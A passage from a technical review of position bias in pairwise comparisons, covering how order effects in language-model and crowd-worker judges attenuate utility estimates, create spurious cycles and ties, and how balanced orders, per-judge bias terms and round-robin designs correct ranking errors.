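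The team tested the correction on 15 judges. They excluded GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, whose sensitivities came out at zero in one fit or the other. These three have the strongest position effects in the In-House data, so the formula predicts the greatest attenuation for them, but the team could not test that prediction.

Nobody knows the true sensitivities of real judges, so Liu and colleagues also simulated eight systems and five judges with known values. With 10,000 judgments, the typical error in the sensitivities was 0.19 for the model without bias terms, 0.046 with b added and 0.038 for the full model. The uncorrected model's 95% confidence intervals got worse with more data, containing the true win probabilities 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000. This happened because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values, which ordinary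 noise would not cause. The simulations favour OSCAR, because the team generated the data from its equation. The wordier system also appeared first on 85% of prompts, so attenuation was not the only source of error.

### Workers who seem to answer at random

Bugakova and colleagues had described the same confusion among crowd workers in 2019. In the rival model CrowdBT, each worker has a reliability η. The chance that the worker picks i over j is

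η × F(gap) + (1 − η) × F(−gap)

A worker with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one with η = 0 reverses it. A worker who always picks the left-hand item agrees with the true ranking about half the time, so the model assigns an η near 0.5. At η = 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every pair, and the worker's answers have no influence on the ranking.

That outcome is right for a worker who ignores the content, but for the wrong reason. It does more harm when a worker compares the items but also leans towards one side. With an order bias of b = 2 and a utility gap of 1, this worker picks the better item 61% of the time over balanced orders, compared with 73% without the bias. CrowdBT can match the 61% rate with an η of 0.74, as if the worker had reported the opposite of their judgment on 26% of trials. A model that includes b would recover the full gap of 1 from the same answers.

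Bugakova and colleagues proposed an alternative, factorBT, in which bias replaces the comparison on some trials and leaves the rest unaffected. They argue that this is better than removing biased workers, because people who choose by position when tired or confused give useful answers the rest of the time.

OSCAR and factorBT imply different amounts of attenuation. If a worker sometimes doesn't compare the items and always takes the first one on those trials, which make up a share D of the total, those choices split evenly between the two items over balanced orders. The slope near equal utility then falls to 1 − D of its true value, compared with 1 − D² when position adds a constant b. With a D of 0.5, the slope falls to half its true value under factorBT and three quarters with a constant b. The difference is larger for unequal options. With a D of 0.2, a true gap of 3 appears as 1.83 if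 the worker is inattentive on some trials and 2.93 if position adds a constant. To predict the attenuation, a researcher therefore needs to know both D and whether position shifts every judgment slightly or replaces some judgments entirely.

The evidence for factorBT is mixed when several biases are present. In a second search-engine experiment, Bugakova and colleagues compared Yandex's results for a query with Google's results for a spoiled version of it, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". They added simulated workers, half of whom always chose the left-hand page and half Yandex. CrowdBT looked more stable than factorBT even though it models no biases, and the team did not explain why. Possibly this was because Yandex's page was the better one in this experiment. Workers who always chose it were always right, so CrowdBT may have rated them as highly reliable.

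### Adding up utilities across people

Attenuation can reverse the total preference of a group, even though it does not reverse any one person's preference when the orders are balanced. Suppose a planner wants the option with the higher total utility for two people choosing between A and B. One person has no order effect and prefers A by 0.6. The other has an order effect of b = 2 and prefers B by 1.0.

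| | True gap, A minus B | Averaged rate for A | Gap implied by that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | +0.60 | 64.6% | +0.60 |
| b = 2 | −1.00 | 38.9% | −0.45 |
| Total | −0.40 | | +0.15 |

The total from averaged choices favours A, although the true total favours B. The planner has in effect given the second person less than half a vote, because that person's habit of favouring whichever option comes first makes their preference look weak. The raw rates also favour A, which the two people together pick 51.7% of the time. Estimating b for each person restores the second person's gap to 1.0 and corrects the total.

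"Correct" here assumes what economists call interpersonal comparability, that is, that a utility gap of a given size stands for the same difference in value for everyone. We cannot establish this from choices, because they let us measure each person's gap only relative to that person's own randomness. Suppose the second person is more careful and makes half as much random error for the same difference in value. Then their gap of 1.0 equals only 0.5 in the first person's units, and A has the higher total after all. Correcting for order removes one reason the units differ between people, but there may be others.

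OSCAR avoids the difficulty by assuming that all judges respond to the same quality scores. A judge with low sensitivity then perceives quality less precisely, rather than caring less about it. This assumption may be reasonable when judges are choosing the more accurate of two answers, but it would be a poor one for people choosing between holidays, who may want different things.

A reversal like the one in the table could explain why GPT-4 overtook claude-v1 on MT-Bench. That ranking combined twenty judges with different order effects, and omitting b gave too little weight to the judges with strong order effects. Another possible explanation is that the models were not shown in each order equally often.

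### Opposite biases that cancel

A group can pass a swap test even if every member has a large order effect. Suppose everyone values A above B by 1, but coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds for half the group and subtracts 2 for the other half.

| | Picks A, A first | Picks A, B first |
|---|---|---|
| Favours first place | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| Favours second place | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| Whole group | 61.1% | 61.1% |

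Swapping the options doesn't change the group's total, so a single b fitted to everyone would be zero. But the group's 61.1% implies a utility gap of 0.45, although every member has a gap of 1. The attenuation is the same as if all of them favoured first place, because 1 − D² doesn't depend on the sign of D. An analyst who checked for an order effect here would find none and still underestimate the gap by more than half.

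The problem is visible in individual answers. If each person sees the pair once in each order, with independent trials, 71% of them pick different options. If they see it twice in the same order, only 24% do. Among those who switch when the order changes, half pick the first-listed option both times and half pick the second-listed one, so the direction of the reversals doesn't reveal the bias as it would if everyone shared it. A researcher has to estimate b separately for each person, or at least compare reversals across orders with reversals when the same order is repeated.

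Panels of language models often include judges with opposite order biases. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in language-model responses, reports order effects for eight judges comparing two versions of a response. Most favoured the version labelled B, but Llama-4-Maverick favoured version A in both conditions. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose confidence interval included zero in both. In the In-House data, gemma-3n-E4B strongly favours the first response and Llama-4-Scout the second. If a panel took half its verdicts from each, its average swap asymmetry between equally good responses would be only 4 points, but by the 1 − D² formula the two judges would keep only 38% and 49% of their sensitivity.

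### When the orders are unequal

All of this assumes that each option comes first equally often. If it does not, first place helps some options more than others, and the error has a direction. Liu and colleagues give an example with a true sensitivity of 1, b = 1 and quality gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons, a model without b estimates the sensitivity at 0.53. Repeating their calculation for other splits gives:

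| Better response comes first | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.53 |
| 50% of the time | 0.80 |
| 60% of the time | 1.08 |

The middle row shows attenuation alone. In the top row, a chance imbalance in the display order adds to the attenuation. In the bottom row, an imbalance in the other direction more than offsets it, so the judge looks slightly more sensitive than it is. An estimate from unbalanced data can therefore look plausible even when position has biased it.

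When order effects are small, imbalance causes far more error than attenuation. Liu and colleagues prove that the error from omitting b grows in proportion to b² when the design is balanced, but can grow in proportion to b when it is unbalanced. With b = 0.2, the estimated slope shrinks by about 1% if the orders are balanced. But if one of two equal options comes first in three quarters of trials, it appears better by 0.10, and if it always comes first, by the full 0.20. Collecting more data with the same imbalance makes the researcher more confident in this false difference.

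For order bias to look like noise, presentation order has to be balanced for each judge and each pair. Suppose A is compared with B and C equally often, always coming first against B and second against C. A comes first in half its comparisons, but its estimated gap over B is too large by b and its estimated gap over C is too small by b.

Cai and colleagues tested how much imbalance matters by comparing balanced orders with a one-sided design that swapped only 5% of the comparisons. They used the five most order-sensitive judges in their study and measured how well the resulting scores predicted human votes. A model that pooled the judges and ignored order did markedly worse with the one-sided design, and even worse when they added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. Models with a separate b for each judge stayed stable on all three benchmarks.

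These corrections are possible only if the data set records which option came first. Many preference data sets list only the winner and loser of each comparison. If the collector randomised the order, a model fitted to such a list ranks the options correctly for a single chooser, but it underestimates the utility gaps by an unknown amount. If the collector did not randomise the order, the ranking may also be wrong.

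## When does order bias create cycles that are not in the preferences?

Order bias can make a consistent chooser seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This happens most easily when each option comes first in one of the three comparisons. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, coming first adds b = 1 to an option's log-odds of being chosen, and the researcher always uses the same order for each pair.

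| Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds that the first option wins | First option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 77% |
| B | C | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 77% |
| C | A | −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 | 65% |

In every row, the option shown first wins most of the time, so the majority choices form a cycle. The chooser values A above C, and C usually beats A only because it comes first. With this display order, a cycle appears whenever b is larger than the largest utility gap, which is 0.4 here.

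The three rates add up to 2.18, which is above the triangle condition's limit of 2, so no random utility model that ignores order can fit them. A smaller order effect is harder to spot. With b = 0.5, the rates are 67%, 67% and 52%, which still form a cycle but add up to 1.86, within the limit. An analyst might then conclude that the chooser resembles the adviser, who ranks the three places differently on different days.

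Other display orders do more damage without producing a cycle. If C always comes before B, and both always come before A, then C beats B 69% of the time, B beats A 69% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. These choices look consistent, but they reverse the true order of preference.

### Consistency scores that depend on the display order

Researchers often count cycles to decide whether a judge is reliable. *EigenBench* (2025), which measures the value alignment of language models from their judgments of each other's responses, tests judge quality with a cycle rate based on three comparisons: j shown before k, k before l, and l before j. This is the circular order in the table above. Taken literally, the definition gives a cycle rate of 100% for a judge that always picks the first response and 0% for one that always picks the second, though neither judge prefers any response to another.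 Asking judges to reflect before choosing reduced almost every measure of bias in these tests, so a fall in the cycle rate could come from weaker order effects alone.

An older measure is Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ. It takes one verdict on each pair and counts the circular triads, sets of three options whose verdicts form a cycle. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of that count to the largest possible count. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that rank people for housing or emergency care, because it needs no correct answers and no statistical model.

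But ζ also depends on the display order. Suppose a judge compares 20 cases in pairs and always picks the one shown first. If the researcher shows each pair in list order, so that case 3 comes before case 8, every verdict follows the list and ζ is 1. If a coin toss decides the order of each pair, a quarter of the triads are circular on average and ζ averages 0.14.

Pokharel and colleagues warn that a high ζ is not enough, since a method that shuffled the cases and then answered consistently with the shuffled order would also score 1. They recommend checking whether separate runs give similar rankings. This would catch the shuffling method, but the judge that always picks the first case would pass both tests unless the list order changed between runs.

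When the researcher knows the display order, the direction of the cycles can reveal order bias. With one choice per pair in the circular order above, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" appears 38% of the time and the opposite cycle 2%. With random orders, each appears about 12% of the time, almost exactly as often as without an order effect.

### What balanced orders restore

Showing every pair equally often in both orders removes the cycle in the example. Averaged over the orders, A beats B 53.9% of the time, B beats C 53.9% of the time and A beats C 57.8% of the time. How much transitivity balancing guarantees depends on the kind of position effect:

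| Position effect | What the averaged rates guarantee |
|---|---|
| The same b for every pair | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| A different b for each pair, equal for its two options | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| A separate bonus for each option | Weak stochastic transitivity, but perhaps not in the order of the utilities |
| An effect that depends on both the pair and which option comes first | Nothing |

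With a constant b, the averaged rates follow a common link function, and strong transitivity follows from that.

If b differs between pairs but helps either member of a pair equally, majority choices still follow the utilities and cannot form a cycle. But strong transitivity can fail, because a large b pulls the average towards 50%. Suppose A's utility is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's. The order effect is 0 for both of those pairs and 4 for A and C. Then A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often, but A beats C only 56% of the time.

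Larger values can break even the triangle condition. If the two smaller gaps are 3 and the order effect between A and C is 10, the averaged rates are 95% for A over B, 95% for B over C and 51% for A over C. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.40. So balanced data can rule out every random utility model even when the majority choices are in the right order. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders, instead of the probabilities, avoids the problem.

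When each option has its own bonus for coming first, the averaged rates rank the options by the sum of their first-place and second-place values. This ranking cannot contain a cycle because it assigns each option a single number, but it may differ from the ranking by utility. Strong transitivity can fail here too. If coming first adds 4 to the values of A and C and subtracts 4 from the value of B, the order effects are zero for A–B and B–C and 4 for A–C, as in the example with rates of 73%, 73% and 56%.

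Balancing the orders can fail to remove a cycle when the effect of coming first depends on the rival. Suppose A, B and C again have utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and that coming first adds 2 to A's utility against B, to B's against C and to C's against A, but adds nothing to the other option in each pair. Over balanced orders, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and C beats A 62% of the time. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether this cycle comes from the presentation or from the chooser's preferences.

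### Ties from reversed verdicts

Many researchers ask a language-model judge about each pair once in each order and record a tie if the winner changes. This rule creates a different kind of inconsistency, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

The pattern is easiest to see in a judge with no randomness. If b = 1, the same option wins in both orders only when the utility gap is greater than 1. If A, B and C have utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, A ties with B and B ties with C because both gaps are 0.6, but A beats C because that gap is 1.2. The ties are intransitive even though the utilities are transitive and the order effect is the same for every pair.

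Economists and psychologists call this structure a semiorder. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, arguing that people cannot perfectly discriminate between utilities. In his model, a person prefers x to y only if u(x) > u(y) + δ, where δ is the just noticeable difference. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) notes that the idea appeared earlier in work by Wiener (1915) and Armstrong (1939), and that Luce named it. For the judge without randomness, scoring reversals as ties gives exactly Luce's model, with b in place of δ.

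A threshold on a single utility scale allows only this one kind of intransitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each gap exceeds the threshold, so the gap between A and C must exceed it too, which rules out a strict cycle. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) presents a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which choosers who apply separate thresholds to two or more criteria can also have strict cycles, so the mix of violations is a clue to their source.

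*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) counted the different kinds of intransitive triads. Six language models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, seeing every pair in both orders. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every model on both sets of texts. Triads in which A beats B, B beats C, but A ties with C made up at most 4.9%. Triads with two ties and one win made up between 3.6% and 29.3%. The rate of intransitivity had a correlation of 0.93 with the rate of reversed verdicts.

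Chance reversals can also produce two ties and one winner, so this pattern doesn't prove an order effect. For the utilities 1.2, 0.6 and 0, a noisy judge with a logistic curve would produce it 31% of the time with no order effect and 40% of the time with an order effect of b = 1. The direction of the reversals is better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in 97% of its reversals on the readability task and in 3% on the essays. Chance reversals would split about evenly, so most of this judge's ties must come from order, and the position it favours changes between tasks.

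Brocai and Becker argue that these triads are often harmless. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the readability pairs, and 27% of its triads had two ties and one winner. Its final ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, close to the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. This fits the semiorder account. If every pair is compared and ties come from a fixed threshold, a higher-utility option never has fewer wins or more losses than a lower-utility one. In the example, A has one win and a tie, B has two ties, and C has a tie and a loss.

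Intransitivity is also a poor measure of order bias because it does not keep rising with the bias. A judge that always picks the first text ties every pair, so it has no violations.

### Other ways to score a reversal

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, also scored reversed verdicts as ties and found that most transitivity violations involved ties. They then replaced this rule with one that adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. The share of five-response sets with at least one violation fell from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

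Summing the probabilities keeps information that a tie discards. For the 80/50 chooser, A's total is 1.3 and B's is 0.7, so A wins. If b is constant and the probabilities are accurate, the sum rule always picks the option with higher utility. It also agreed more often with human-verified labels, but that comparison favours it, because any tie counted as an error when the label named a winner.

Another rule picks the winner at random when the two orders disagree, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does when choosing among candidate solutions. On average this gives each option half a win, the same as a tie, but it can create strict cycles. Suppose A beats C, and the two orders disagree both for A against B and for B against C. A quarter of the time, the random picks make B beat A and C beat B, which completes a cycle.

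Some researchers now report order-sensitive pairs separately. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare research proposals by four language models. Of 1,200 pairs of proposals, 950 had the same winner in both orders. The other 250 either reversed or included a tie, and the researchers left them out of the ranking but published how many there were for each pair of models. When the proposals came from the two strongest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72 of 200 pairs were order-sensitive. When they came from GPT-5.2 and the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 16 were.

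This practice shows readers which comparisons the judge could not settle and lets them test the ranking under different assumptions. Scoring all 250 cases as ties did not change the order of the four models. Assigning every case in the least favourable way could swap the top two models with each other, or the bottom two, but kept the top two above the bottom two. The fitted gaps need more caution than the ranking, because dropping reversed pairs makes a judge look more decisive than it is.

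### Testing for a real cycle

Data from both orders allow a direct test. For each pair, calculate the log-odds that the first option wins in each of the two orders. Half the difference between them removes a constant b and leaves the utility gap. Then add these half-differences around the cycle. For the original example:

| Pair | First option's log-odds | After swapping | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
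| A, then B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, then C | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C, then A | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The half-differences add up to zero. They must if each option has one utility and b is constant, because going around a cycle adds and subtracts every utility once. The unswapped log-odds in the second column add up to 3, which is three times b, so the apparent cycle comes entirely from the order effect.

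A sum of zero doesn't prove that b is constant, because the sum is also zero if b varies between pairs or if each option has its own bonus. In both cases, the half-differences still come from one number per option.

A nonzero sum doesn't prove there is a cycle either. For the túngara frogs choosing between mating calls, the log-odds for B over A, A over C and C over B add up to 1.39, but the majority choices rank the calls B, A, C. The sum tests whether one utility per option and a logistic curve can explain the choices. For a majority cycle, all three half-differences must have the same sign. Even a cycle that passes that test could come from an order effect that depends on the particular rival, like the one that survived balancing.

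Mathematicians call this sum the curl. It is one part of the Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise data into a component that fits a single ranking, one of local cycles and one of longer cycles. Pokharel and colleagues describe ζ as a one-number summary of the curl. If each pair was presented in only one order, the curl includes b or three times b, depending on how the three pairs were arranged.

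Sampling error is large even with 600 choices. With 100 trials in each order of each pair, the standard error of the sum in the example is 0.28. A real cycle in which each option beats the next 55% of the time, once the order effect is removed, has a sum of 0.60, which is only about two standard errors from zero.

Majority cycles also appear by chance. With the same utilities and b = 1, about 8% of experiments with 20 trials in each order would show a strict majority cycle in the averaged rates, compared with about 1% of experiments with 100 trials in each order. The risk grows with the number of options. Twenty options form 1,140 triads, so testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 57 false alarms on average if there were no real cycles. Only 171 of the triad sums are independent, and testing them all together is safer than searching for the most striking triad.

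### Cycles in language-model judgments

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate position bias from other sources of intransitivity. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge responses from 20 language models to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge saw every pair of responses twice in each order, and the team averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to the two possible answers. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

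Xu and colleagues first examined four sets of three models, ranging from clearly unequal to closely matched. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate for the closely matched models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, regardless of how closely the models were matched. Most of these cases involved ties. When the researchers removed the tie zone, the rates were at most 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

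To isolate position bias, Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if the judge favoured the same response in both orders for all three pairs, and ambiguous otherwise. Of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 intransitive cases across the four sets, 178 were on ambiguous instructions. They conclude that position bias is a major cause of intransitivity but not the only one, because intransitive cases also occurred on consistent instructions.

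The split probably exaggerates the role of position. A pair with the same winner in both orders can average close to 50% only if the judge was nearly undecided both times, so the consistent group necessarily has few ties. Strict cycles are a fairer comparison. For the closely matched models, they occurred on 22 of 588 ambiguous instructions (3.7%) and 1 of 217 consistent ones (0.5%). Even this difference may partly reflect how close the contests were, since close pairs reverse more often and also produce more cycles by chance. The evidence for a cause other than position is equally weak, resting on two cases out of 180.

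A test of different prompts does not clearly separate the two causes. GPT-4-Turbo showed less position bias when it explained its reasoning before choosing, with consistent instructions rising from 217 to 301, but strict cycles also rose from 23 to 47. All the additional cycles were on ambiguous instructions, so reversals may still explain them. If reasoning makes a judge very confident in each order, the probabilities for a reversed pair average almost exactly 50%, and tiny differences decide the winner.

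Compared with using one random order, averaging both orders reduced intransitive cases by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. More than 96% of instructions were ambiguous for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so averaging turned many of its confident but contradictory verdicts into ties, which then counted as violations of transitivity.

### Rankings from one opponent or from all

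When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders, they found no majority cycle among the 20 models. With one randomly chosen judgment per pair and instruction, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. In the full data, all three contests are within about one percentage point of 50%. The standard error with 805 yes-or-no verdicts would be 1.8 points, so this cycle could easily be noise.

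The full data contain milder departures from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses won 50% against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. The model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. If the verdicts were independent yes-or-no votes, the discrepancy would be about one and a half standard errors. The discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean the judge was inconsistent on any instruction, because averages over many instructions can violate the product rule even if the judge obeys it on each one.

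Such discrepancies matter when a benchmark compares every model with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the opponent in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results of a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and compared both methods with human votes from Chatbot Arena.

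| Correlation with the human ranking | One fixed opponent | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, no length control | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Spearman, length control | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Kendall, no length control | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Kendall, length control | 82.1% | 86.3% |

Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings place in the same order. Twenty models form 190 pairs. With length control, the round-robin ranking disagrees with the human ranking on 13 pairs, and the fixed-opponent ranking disagrees on 17. Length control makes a much larger difference than the choice between round-robin and fixed-opponent comparisons, reducing the fixed-opponent disagreements from 35 to 17.

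The round-robin tournament also uses 190 matchups instead of 19, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. A researcher could test this by giving the fixed-opponent method ten times as many instructions, or by running the tournament on a tenth of the instructions.
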